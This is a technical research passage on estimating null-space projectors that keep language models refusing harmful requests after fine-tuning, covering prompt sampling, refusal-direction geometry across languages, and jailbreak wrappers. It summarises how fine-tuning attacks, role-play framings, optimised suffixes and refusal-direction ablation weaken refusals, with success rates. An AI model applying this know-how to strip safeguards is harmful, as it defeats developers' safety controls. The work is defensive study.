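Null-space methods place their cutoff among the smallest eigenvalues, where gaps are usually tiny, so the theorem does not guarantee which of the weak directions end up protected. Most requests have hidden states with little length along any of these directions, so swapping one for another barely changes the average leakage. But the swap can greatly affect a rare kind of request whose hidden states lie mostly along one of them.

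The bound also assumes independent states, and tokens from the same prompt are not independent. They share a topic, and each later state depends on the earlier words. The effect is easiest to see for the average of a single coordinate. If any two states from one prompt have correlation ρ, then B prompts of L tokens are worth

n_eff = BL / (1 + (L − 1)ρ)

independent states. With 520 prompts of 18 tokens, n_eff is 9,360 if ρ is 0 and 520 if ρ is 1. At an assumed ρ of 0.3 it is about 1,530. Recording more tokens per prompt therefore raises the rank of X faster than it adds information about the range of harmful requests. Eighteen tokens of a request about bombs are still one request about bombs.

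### How stable a single direction is

The difference in means needs fewer prompts, because no eigenvalue gap is involved. Its expected squared error is

tr(S_harmful)/n_h + tr(S_harmless)/n_b

where each S is the covariance of the states around their class average. The error is small as soon as the gap between the two averages is large compared with the scatter of individual prompts.

A few dozen prompts seem to be enough to estimate a refusal direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, repeatedly drew 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones, and computed a difference in means from each sample. Within a single category of refusal, the directions from different samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99. Some of this agreement comes from overlap between the samples. The hate-speech category, for example,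 has at most 50 prompts, so any two samples of 32 share at least 14.

A second test avoids the problem. Joad and colleagues compared the direction computed from all 11,872 refused harmful requests and 8,048 answered harmless ones with the directions from 100 samples of 32 requests of each kind. The average cosine was 0.96, and the lowest was 0.90.

Other behaviours need more examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) studies steering vectors, which are differences in means added to the hidden states to change behaviour. For each of 36 datasets of contrasting answers, it compares a vector from 500 pairs with vectors from subsets of those pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity between the subset and 500-pair vectors exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Agreement with a fresh sample would be somewhat lower, because the subsets came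 from the same pairs as the reference and the cosine therefore had to reach 1 at 500.

This kind of stability means only that more prompts of the same type would give the same direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that changing the type of prompt around the same samples produced vectors with pairwise cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. The vectors still steered the models about equally well on average, but about a third of individual samples moved in the wrong direction.

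Joad and colleagues found a milder version of this for refusal. Directions from their large pool and from XSTest, which contrasts unsafe requests with harmless ones that look unsafe, had an average cosine of 0.70, or an angle of about 46 degrees. Directions from different samples of the large pool differ by only about 16 degrees, so adding more prompts from that pool would not close the gap.

We can also infer little from these results about how many prompts a null-space projector needs, because a difference in means is one strong direction, while the projector depends on hundreds or thousands of weaker ones.

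### Missing kinds and repeated ones

If a fraction p of the prompts in a pool involve a particular kind of harm, the chance that a random sample of n prompts includes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of the pool | 120 prompts | 220 prompts | 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

If ten kinds of harm each make up 1% of prompts, a random sample of 120 would miss three of them on average, while a sample of 520 would usually miss none. A sample needs 299 prompts to have a 95% chance of including a given 1% kind at least once. Even then, it may include only one request of that kind, which is little data for protecting the whole kind.

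Missing kinds of prompt probably can't explain the GuardSpace curve on their own. The HS fell by about 20 points between 120 and 220 prompts, so the missing kinds would have to make up at least a fifth of the test prompts. A kind that common in the pool would almost never be absent from 120 draws. The explanation works only if some kinds were rare in the pool but common in the BeaverTails test set. That is possible, since the two come from different datasets, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the HS by category.

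An exact copy of a prompt adds nothing to the span, and a near-copy usually adds only a very weak direction. If the original prompt's state is x and the near-copy's is x + ε, with ε small and orthogonal to x, the new eigenvalue of C is about ‖ε‖²/2.

Adding the near-copy (3, 1, 0.1) to the harmful state (3, 1, 0) from the earlier example gives eigenvalues of about 20 and 0.005. A cut-off of 0.01 therefore discards the direction the second prompt adds, while an exact cut-off protects the whole third axis because of a trivial difference in wording. In both cases, the unsampled harmful state (3, 3, 0) has a leakage of 20%. If the second prompt is (3, 2, 0) instead, the set still contains two prompts, but the leakage of (3, 3, 0) is zero with an exact cut-off.

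A developer can also use leakage to measure redundancy, by computing a candidate prompt's leakage under the projector built so far. A value near zero means the prompt would add almost nothing. Always choosing the candidate with the highest leakage would build a varied set quickly, but it would also favour prompts with typing errors or odd formatting, because these produce unusual hidden states too. The studies discussed here don't report a redundancy check. The GuardSpace prompts may well have needed one, since two of the three examples in the method's diagram are requests for instructions on making explosives.

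A simpler way to get variety is a stratified sample, which takes a fixed number of prompts from each category. Peng and colleagues describe 1,400 BeaverTails prompts, 100 from each of its 14 harm categories. Stratification helps most when the sample is small. With 120 prompts, an even split gives each of the 14 categories eight or nine, while a random draw includes about one prompt, and often none, from a category that makes up 1% of the dataset.

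A random draw of 1,400 prompts would almost certainly include the 1% category, but with about 14 prompts instead of the 100 it gets under stratification. At this size, stratification therefore changes the category's weight in C. It makes the eigenvalues of directions found only in that category about seven times as large, so they are more likely to exceed a cut-off. The weight matters even more for SaLoRA, which uses 32 directions per layer, but not at all for an exact null space.

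Because stratification relies on labels, a hundred prompts in one category can still be nearly identical, and a kind of harm that the labels leave out may be missing from the sample. There is no direct evidence that stratification improves a projector. Peng and colleagues don't compare their set with a random one or confirm that they built the projector from it. The 1,177 BeaverTails prompts in their appendix can't be split evenly across the dataset's 14 categories, because 1,177 is not a multiple of 14. GuardSpace's equal mix of three corpora, which is stratified by source, did about as well as the single corpora.

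### How far apart the kinds of refusal lie

Stratifying by category is worth doing only if the categories correspond to different directions. Joad and colleagues measured the directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT, using prompts from SORRY-Bench, XSTest, CoCoNot and WildGuardMix, a collection for training and testing safety classifiers. Some categories concern harm, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Others concern requests that are incomplete, impossible to answer or beyond what the model can do.

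The table gives the cosine between the differences in means for some pairs. The last column is 1 − cos², which would be the leakage of the second direction if a projector protected only the first.

| Pair of directions | Cosine | Angle | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes (both SORRY-Bench) | 0.92 | 23° | 16% |
| Help with crimes and unqualified advice (both SORRY-Bench) | 0.80 | 37° | 37% |
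| General safety (WildGuardMix) and help with crimes (SORRY-Bench) | 0.73 | 43° | 46% |
| General safety (WildGuardMix) and general safety (CoCoNot) | 0.66 | 48° | 56% |
| General safety (WildGuardMix) and incomplete requests (CoCoNot) | 0.13 | 83° | 98% |

The 11 directions overlap substantially. The largest eigenvalue of their 11 × 11 cosine matrix is about 6.7, so one shared direction accounts for roughly 61% of their total squared length.

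The source of the prompts appears to matter as much as the kind of harm. The two general safety directions, which come from different datasets, are further apart than the directions for hate speech and help with crimes, which come from the same dataset. The choice of harmless prompts may explain part of this. Joad and colleagues also used WildGuardMix's harmless prompts for the SORRY-Bench and CoCoNot categories, so each SORRY-Bench direction includes the difference in style between SORRY-Bench and WildGuardMix. This makes the SORRY-Bench directions look more alike. Dataset style does not explain everything, though, because CoCoNot's safety category is closer to the SORRY-Bench categories than to CoCoNot's incomplete requests.

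### Whether different directions have different effects

Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the models' hidden states. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. They conclude that the directions act as a single control for whether the model refuses and differ mainly in how it refuses. For instance, the direction for incomplete requests produced replies such as "I'm not sure what you mean", while the safety directions produced moral or legal objections.

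Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything. At a lower strength (30 instead of 100), the 11 directions still made Gemma refuse 91% to 99% of harmful requests, but the share of harmless requests it refused ranged from 38% to 82%. The same limitation weakens a test of sample size in the paper. Computing directions from up to 128 prompts instead of 32 changed the refusal rates by at most four percentage points, but the rates were already close to 100%.

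To explain the similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features that the categories share. For each category, they ranked each feature by how much more often it fired on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. They report that all 11 categories share 878 of their top 1,000 features at layer 9, but that number must be wrong, because two of the categories share only 787. An overlap of up to 787 would still be large.

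Removing directions gives more relevant evidence about fine-tuning, where refusals weaken. In Gemma, removing the direction for help with crimes made the model answer 14.1% of the harmful prompts it had refused, while removing any one of the other ten directions made it answer at most 3.1%. The model can therefore keep refusing after one category's direction is removed.

A mixed set of prompts might capture more. According to the paper's main text, a direction from all 11 categories reverses 87.1% of refusals in Qwen-7B-Chat, 69.5% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 81.1% in Gemma, but the appendix gives those figures for other sets of prompts. The 87.1% comes from prompts drawn from WildGuardMix alone, and the other two are the best of five draws from a set filtered for clear refusals. The table shows the percentage of refusals reversed, averaged over five draws except in the last row, which has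 only one set.

| Prompts that the model should decline | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 from each of the 11 categories | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| 5 from each of the 11 categories | 27.0 | 29.6 | 43.3 |
| Short questions from the categories that drew a clear refusal | 51.4 | 65.5 | 78.9 |
| 32 from WildGuardMix, filtered for refusals | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |

Mixing categories did not help by itself. The single-source set beat the plain mixture in every model, and five prompts per category did worse than three. Choosing prompts with clear refusals made a much larger difference. Results also varied more across samples than expected from the cosines. In Qwen, the five draws of 33 mixed prompts reversed between 16.8% and 63.8% of refusals.

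One likely reason is that a difference in means averages over every kind of refusal in the prompt set. The resulting direction reflects what those refusals share, so adding incomplete or unanswerable requests makes it less specific to safety. A null-space projector protects the whole span rather than an average, so variety that weakens a contrast direction could still improve the projector, though it would leave fewer directions available for fine-tuning.

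### Several directions from one pool of prompts

Refusal can also involve more than one direction even with the same prompts. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient descent to search for directions instead of averaging hidden states. As in Arditi and colleagues' work, a direction had to cause refusal when added and prevent it when removed, with little other effect.

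They then looked for sets of orthogonal vectors b₁, …, b_N such that every combination with non-negative weights worked in the same way:

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

These combinations form a cone. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. As they added dimensions, more of the directions inside the cone had little effect. Cones could have more dimensions in larger Qwen models, perhaps because those models' hidden states have more coordinates.

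Orthogonal directions may not be separate mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a direction orthogonal to the difference in means, the difference-in-means direction also became weaker in the model's later layers. They therefore also required that removing either direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this requirement and still affected refusal. In Gemma-2-2B, removing more of them together made the model answer more harmful requests, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference in means.

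A projector that protects only the difference in means would leave these other directions open to fine-tuning. More prompts would not help, because an average over any number of prompts is still one vector. The developer would have to protect several directions, either by finding them separately or by keeping more of the span.

Wollschläger and colleagues changed hidden states while the model was running and did not train its weights, so their experiments do not establish that fine-tuning acts through the independent directions. They did test whether prompts alone can affect one of these directions, by optimising a string of text to suppress it. The string got past the model's refusals 36% of the time, but ordinary requests and training data are not optimised this way.

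The five dimensions describe ways to switch refusal on and off, and they aren't known to correspond to kinds of harm. They don't imply that five prompts would be enough, because a null-space projector has to hold a layer's response to the whole hidden state fixed, and that state also varies with topic, wording and token position.

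## The language of the prompts

GuardSpace and CWAC use English prompt collections, but a customer may fine-tune the model on Portuguese data or offer it to Swahili speakers. How well an English estimation set protects refusals in these cases depends on how similar the hidden states of translated requests are to those of English requests.

### Two parts of a hidden state

A simple model treats a request's hidden state as a sum:

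x = c + m + h

Here c is what all prompts share, m represents the language, and h represents harmfulness or refusal. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) estimates the language part from texts translated into many languages, by averaging the hidden states for each language and subtracting the average over all languages. Because the texts have the same content, the remainder should mostly reflect the language.

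The difference in means loses m as long as the harmful and harmless prompts are in the same language. The second-moment matrix C keeps it, through the term n·μμᵀ. For n English prompts with marker m_en, the average state is μ = c + m_en + h̄, where h̄ is the average of h, and no other language's marker appears. If half the prompts were in Swahili, with marker m_sw and the same h̄, C would gain the term

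(n/4)(m_en − m_sw)(m_en − m_sw)ᵀ

and the direction separating the two languages would join the safety subspace.

In the three-dimensional example, the third coordinate now marks the language, with 0 for English and 2 for Swahili. The English harmful states are still (3, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0), and their Swahili translations are (3, 1, 2) and (3, 2, 2). The harmless states are (3, 0, 0) in English and (3, 0, 2) in Swahili, so the difference in means is (0, 1.5, 0) in both languages and they have the same refusal direction. Yet the Swahili state (3, 1, 2) has a leakage of 4/14, or 29%, under the English projector. The projected update (0, 0, 2) shifts every Swahili output by 4 without changing any English output.

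The hidden states of real models differ strongly by language. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), linear classifiers identified the language of a text from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onward. But one marker per language is too simple to describe these differences. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), removing an estimated language subspace from models' hidden states lowered the accuracy of an already trained classifier towards chance, but a new classifier trained on what was left still identified the language almost perfectly. A single Swahili prompt would therefore probably not cover everything that distinguishes Swahili states from English ones.

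The gap may be widest at the first layer. A Thai translation shares few tokens with its English original, so at that layer an English prompt set protects the translation only if the Thai token vectors happen to lie in the span of the English ones.

### Whether languages share a refusal direction

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages (German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Japanese, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba). They gave three chat models 572 harmful requests in each language. The table shows the percentage of these requests that the models answered in six of the 14 languages.

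| Model | English | German | Japanese | Korean | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 3.5 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 10.0 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.6 | 13.5 | 22.2 | 23.4 | 21.0 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 4.5 | 56.6 |

They then computed a difference-in-means direction from English prompts and removed it from the hidden states while the models answered in other languages. Compliance rose sharply in every language, in these models and in others from the Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Removing a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also brought compliance to around 90% or more in the other safety-aligned languages, including English. Directions computed from Yoruba prompts, however, transferred poorly. Adding the English direction to Gemma's hidden states lowered compliance to zero in most languages, but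 only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal directions run roughly parallel across languages, and that refusal remains weaker in some languages because the model separates harmful from harmless prompts less clearly in them. Their separation scores only partly support this explanation. In Llama, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba, although the model refused nearly all the German requests and few of the Yoruba ones.

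Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, dispute this explanation. They extended the dataset to 23 languages and found that refusal of harmful requests averaged 87.9% in languages with plenty of web text and 43.9% in those with very little. A harmfulness direction computed from ten well-resourced languages still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones in most of the less-resourced languages. But harmful prompts in these languages scored lower along the direction than in the well-resourced ones, and the models needed more of the direction added before refusals peaked.

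Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, paint a bleaker picture for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how much of the English refusal direction the corresponding direction in each language recovers:

retained share = (r_enᵀ r_other) / ‖r_en‖²

In the tabulated results for layer 16 of three models, the share was below 10% except for Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. The cosine in that best case was 0.46, so a projector protecting only the English direction would leave the Swahili direction with 79% leakage.

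These findings are partly compatible, because a small but consistent gap between harmful and harmless prompts gives a good ranking and a low retained share. But some of the shares are negative. Amharic's share in Llama was −7.4%, so harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction. This is hard to reconcile with the good rankings, which also cover Amharic. The two studies used different prompts and layers, and Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages while Oppong and colleagues used only English, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

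Pooling may itself help. In two of the three models Aziz and colleagues tested, removing the pooled direction reduced refusals more than removing the English one, and in the third the effects were similar. This experiment comes closest to comparing English-only and multilingual estimation sets, but it concerns a single direction and involves no fine-tuning.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested three more languages on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model answered.

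| Source of the removed direction | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

She concludes that directions from languages where the model seldom refuses don't reliably affect refusal in any language. That is fair for Bashkir but too strong for Tajik, whose direction raised compliance by 28 points in English and 47 in Belarusian. Still, the direction from English prompts works in all four languages, while the Bashkir one has almost no effect in English.

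### Why a shared direction is not enough

A projector built from English states contains the English refusal direction. If the model uses the same direction for refusal in another language, fine-tuning cannot change how a projected layer responds to the component of a state along that direction, but it can still change how the layer responds to the rest of the state.

In the example, the projected update shifts harmful and harmless Swahili outputs by the same amount, 4. This preserves the gap between them, but, as with the contrast projector, the model may still lose its refusals. If later layers trigger a refusal only above a certain level, a shift common to all Swahili prompts can push the harmful ones below it. Aziz and colleagues found something similar in models that had not been fine-tuned for a customer, where harmful and harmless prompts were separated but the scores were too low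 to produce refusals reliably.

### Fine-tuning in one language, refusals in another

Without a projector, damage spreads easily between languages. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B-Instruct on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, all in English. They counted an answer as unsafe only if two automatic judges agreed.

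| Test language | Unsafe before (%) | Unsafe after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 50.8 |
| Italian | 6.1 | 50.2 |
| Chinese | 0.0 | 48.6 |
| Bengali | 9.0 | 40.0 |
| Arabic | 3.4 | 42.5 |

Training on translations of the same data into other languages also spread the damage widely.

Harmless data has less predictable effects. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained six small models with LoRA on 1,000 ordinary examples in each of nine languages. Before this training, Gemma-3-1B-IT answered 30.2% of harmful English requests. The share rose to 65.5% after training in English, 72.0% after Portuguese and 76.8% after Hindi. Training in English hardly changed how many harmful English requests Gemma-3-4B-IT answered, but after training in Portuguese it answered four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as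 before. In Qwen3-0.6B, compliance mostly fell, perhaps because the model was getting worse in general.

For an English projector, the language of the customer's data should matter a great deal. As with NSPO, projection turns the gradient from a training token with hidden state x into δ(Px)ᵀ. Under plain gradient descent on the full weights, the change in output that this causes on a harmful request with state z is proportional to

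(Px)ᵀ(Pz)

This product is large when x and z are exposed in the same directions. Swahili training data and harmful Swahili requests share the Swahili marker, which the English projector leaves free. English training data has little of that marker, so it should disturb Swahili refusals less, even though the leakage is the same. In the example, Swahili states could produce the row (0, 0, 2), but English states could not because their third coordinate is zero.

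LoRA weakens this argument, because the random starting values of A point in all directions and part of the update lies along them. Still, an English estimation set is probably riskiest when a customer both trains and deploys the model in another language. The experiments described so far with GuardSpace and CWAC do not cover this case.

### Projectors built from several languages

No published method appears to build a refusal-preserving projector from multilingual prompts. The nearest is a weight-editing method from Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*. They chose a weight change that moves a model's activations on harmful requests in weaker languages towards its activations on English ones. The objective has three terms:

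‖X_low ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_safe ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

D is the gap to close. The hidden states are rows in this notation, so ΔW multiplies them on the right. The middle term borrows the null-space idea but applies it as a penalty rather than an exact constraint. Because X_safe contains harmless prompts, as in NSPO, this term protects the model's usefulness, not its refusals.

*Safety Kernel* (2026) trains LoRA adapters on harmful prompts and safe responses in several languages, and lets them alter only the output neurons that matter to safety across languages. A defence could do the reverse and hold those neurons' outputs fixed for any given input. Like SaLoRA's constraint, this would apply to prompts in any language, but the inputs to those neurons could still drift if fine-tuning changed earlier layers.

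Freezing the weights that matter across languages is less promising. Poppi and colleagues located these weights, froze them and repeated the fine-tuning attack, which then worked by changing other weights. When they transplanted the newly altered weights into the original Qwen model, it gave unsafe answers to 30.5% of English requests, compared with 31.7% for the weights they had located first.

An English prompt set might protect some languages better than others. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that well-resourced languages share only a small set of safety-related pathways with other languages. Languages that share more of these pathways are safer to begin with, and lose more safety when the pathways are blocked.

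### A test of English-only and mixed sets

A direct test would compare two versions of the same 520 harmful requests. One would be entirely in English, and the other would have 130 requests each in English, Hindi, Thai and Swahili. The researchers would need to match the number of free directions in each layer and the number of recorded tokens, since a tokeniser may split Thai or Swahili text into more pieces than English text.

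Before training, they would measure leakage at each layer on translations of new requests, including some in a language that neither set contains. They would then fine-tune the model under each projector, once on English task data and once on the same data in each test language. Afterwards, they would measure HS on those requests and compare it with the original model's HS in the same language. With 572 requests per language, as in Wang and colleagues' data, the 95% interval around an HS of 10% is about 2.5 points either way.

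If the English-only set produced high leakage on translations and a rise in HS that the mixed set prevented, that would show that developers need multilingual prompts. If leakage were high but HS stayed low in every language, the exposed directions would not matter much for refusal. A third set, with harmful requests in English and harmless prompts in the other languages, would show whether covering the language markers is enough. It is enough in the example, because the harmless Swahili state (3, 0, 2) covers the third axis as well as a harmful one would.

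The mixed set might also weaken protection in English. Zhang and colleagues found much weaker protection with 120 prompts than with 220 or more, so 130 English prompts may be too few unless the translated requests also provide protection in English.

### Languages in which the model seldom refuses

A projector preserves compliance as well as refusal, so adding prompts in a language where the model seldom refuses mostly preserves unsafe answers. At the rate Wang and colleagues measured, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would answer about 431 of 520 Yoruba prompts. Recording only the requests the model refuses, as CWAC does, would leave about 89 prompts. Without the Yoruba prompts, fine-tuning could weaken the few refusals that exist, but a customer could also train the model to refuse more in Yoruba.

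A better order is to improve the model's safety in the weak language first and record the hidden states afterwards. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that safety training in many languages made attacks succeed much less often, and that languages absent from the training data improved almost as much as those in it. The developer may therefore not need safety data in every language. However, the training often made models refuse more harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. A projector computed afterwards would preserve any of those refusals whose hidden states fall within its span.

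## Jailbreak framing in the estimation set

A jailbreak can leave a request intact and change only the text around it, called a wrapper, for example by giving the model a role to play. GuardSpace and CWAC estimate their projectors from plain requests, so they fully protect the model's behavior on a wrapped request only if its hidden states fall within the span of those from plain requests. Adding wrapped requests to the estimation set creates another problem, because the model often answers them and a projector preserves answers as well as refusals.

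### How a wrapper reaches the request

The position of the jailbreak wrapper matters because a hidden state depends only on the current token and earlier ones. If the whole wrapper comes after the request, the request's tokens have the same states as in the plain prompt, so a projector built from all of those tokens still protects them. The only new states are those of the wrapper and the closing template tokens, where the model generates the first word of its answer.

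If the wrapper comes first, the request's tokens still enter the first layer with their usual embeddings. Attention then mixes in information from the wrapper, after which their states differ from the recorded ones. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) sets out to test the hypothesis that jailbreaks work because the request's tokens attend too much to the wrapper. This explanation could apply only to text placed before the request, since a token cannot attend to later ones.

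Some jailbreaks reword the request itself, for instance to make it more persuasive. Even the vectors entering the first layer are then different.

### What role-play changes

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) measured how role-play affects the difference between harmful and harmless requests. They paired 520 AdvBench and 400 HarmBench requests with harmless ones with the same topic and form. They placed both versions in four wrappers, which presented the task as academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a red-team exercise or historical case analysis.

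The tests covered Qwen3-14B and three smaller models: Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Depending on the model and benchmark, they refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the plain harmful requests but only 0% to 10.4% of those placed in jailbreak wrappers, averaged over the four wrappers.

Let r be the difference in means between the plain harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, and let δ be the same difference for the wrapped versions. Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much of r survives, with the formula that Oppong and colleagues used to compare languages:

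retained contrast = (δᵀr) / ‖r‖²

A value of 1 means that the contrast along r is as strong as before. For AdvBench requests that the wrapper made the models stop refusing, the value in late layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request's tokens but 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens that open the reply. Where the models still refused, the value at the opening of the reply was 0.26 to 0.30. (These ranges cover the three models with enough requests in both groups.)

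The Llama and Qwen models received a system message with the plain requests but not with the wrapped ones, which may explain some of the change. Gemma had no system message in either case but showed the same pattern, with 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the reply.

The Gemma results also allow a rough estimate of how much of the wrapped contrast a projector would miss. At the start of the reply, the wrapped contrast was 25% as long as the plain one. Together with the retained value of 0.11, this implies a cosine of about 0.46 between the two contrasts. A projector that protected only the plain contrast would leave about 79% of the wrapped contrast's squared length unprotected there, compared with about 28% at the request's tokens. A projector that protected the full span of the plain requests would do better, but Chowdhury and colleagues did not measure leakage from such a span.

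The researchers also tested whether the lost contrast matters by adding it back at the opening of the reply. The models then refused up to 100% of the wrapped requests they had stopped refusing. This figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the best settings and used the same requests to compute the contrast and to test it.

In a further experiment, they divided each wrapper into a persona, a scenario and a suffix containing the task and output instructions. Adding the scenario to a prompt that already had the suffix raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points on average, and adding the suffix to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Each had a smaller effect alone. An estimation set that includes the parts only separately could therefore miss the activation states that arise when they are combined.

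CWAC projects only a feed-forward matrix, but these effects can depend on attention heads. In Llama, replacing the outputs of three attention heads at layer 15 with those recorded without the scenario lowered harmful compliance by 56.2 points on held-out requests. Only CWAC's penalty on feature changes could limit damage in those heads.

### Suffixes, persuasion and templates

Role-play is only one kind of framing. Zhao and colleagues examined three others in the models from their experiments on token positions: optimised strings of characters added after the request, persuasive rewordings, and fixed jailbreak templates with a slot for the request. For each prompt they computed a harmfulness reading, averaged over the L layers:

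harmfulness = (1/L) Σ [cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)]

Here h is the state at the last token of the instruction, and each μ is the average state for one class, estimated from 100 prompts. A positive reading means the state is closer to the harmful average. A similar refusal reading uses the state at the last template token and the averages for refused and accepted requests.

The suffixes and templates generally made the refusal reading negative, but the harmfulness reading often stayed positive. Persuasion sometimes made the harmfulness reading negative too. The table shows the percentage of successful jailbreak prompts that still had a positive harmfulness reading.

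| Model | Suffix | Persuasion | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

With the templates, this measure failed to detect the harm in nearly half of the Qwen2 cases, even though Chowdhury and colleagues found a strong contrast at the request. Both results can hold because a wrapper that moves harmful and harmless requests by the same amount leaves the contrast between them unchanged but can still bring a harmful request closer to the harmless average. This common shift also affects a projector's leakage, which depends on the whole hidden state.

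### Personas and refusal

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied personas by changing hidden states directly, without a jailbreak prompt. They computed a "compliant persona" direction from the difference between hidden states under instructions to answer fully and those under instructions to be evasive, then added it at layer 20 while the models processed 313 harmful prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark.

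| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: refused (%) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8 | 67.1 |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| Persona added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6 | 32.3 |

The recovery at layer 20 is almost guaranteed, because the removal comes immediately after the addition and mostly cancels it. The result at layer 22 is more informative, because the model has by then processed the altered state through two more layers. Removing the persona direction there still restores most refusals, while removing a random direction does not.

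Zhong and Li conclude that the persona controls whether the model expresses a refusal that earlier layers have already computed. Their experiment does not fully separate persona from refusal, since some of the evasive instructions told the model to refuse. The persona direction may therefore contain part of the difference between answering and refusing. Not all of the lost refusals became harmful answers. In Llama, 42.2% of the responses were harmful, and 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful and were typically incoherent or off topic.

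The geometry is still a reason not to protect only a refusal direction. At layer 20, the cosine between the persona and refusal directions was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so protecting only the refusal direction would leave the persona direction with a leakage of about 97% in Llama and 92% in Qwen. An estimation set of plain requests may not do much better if every prompt uses the same default persona, because the recorded states then vary little along the persona direction.

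The customer's training data matters for the same reason it does with language. If the customer trains the model on role-play dialogues, those dialogues may be exposed in the same directions as harmful requests wrapped in a jailbreak framing. Plain task data should overlap less with those requests.

### Three policies for wrapped prompts

A developer can leave jailbreak-wrapped requests out of the estimation set, include only those the model still refuses, or use the activations from the plain version of a request as a target for the wrapped version.

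The three-dimensional example shows the difference. The third coordinate now represents the wrapper, a layer has the weights (0, 2, −1), and the model refuses when the layer's output is at least 1. The model then refuses both plain requests and the second wrapped one, but answers the first wrapped one. A customer's fine-tuning would add the row (5, −4, −1). The table gives the layer's output under each policy.

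| Request | Original | Plain only, after fine-tuning | Refused wrapped added, after fine-tuning | Plain targets, before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (3, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Plain (3, 2, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrapped (3, 1, 2) | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrapped (3, 2, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If the estimation set contains only plain requests, the projector reduces the update to (0, 0, −1), which doesn't change the model's response to either plain request but makes it answer the second wrapped request. This policy restricts learning the least and never deliberately preserves a successful jailbreak. It makes sense if the model already answers nearly all wrapped requests, since fine-tuning then has few refusals of wrapped requests to remove.

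**Wrapped requests that the model still refuses.** Adding (3, 2, 2) to the estimation set saves that refusal. This extends CWAC's filter for refused prompts to wrapped ones, but the filter does not entirely prevent the projector from preserving compliance. The wrapped request that the model answers lies in the new span, because

(3, 1, 2) = (3, 2, 2) + (3, 1, 0) − (3, 2, 0)

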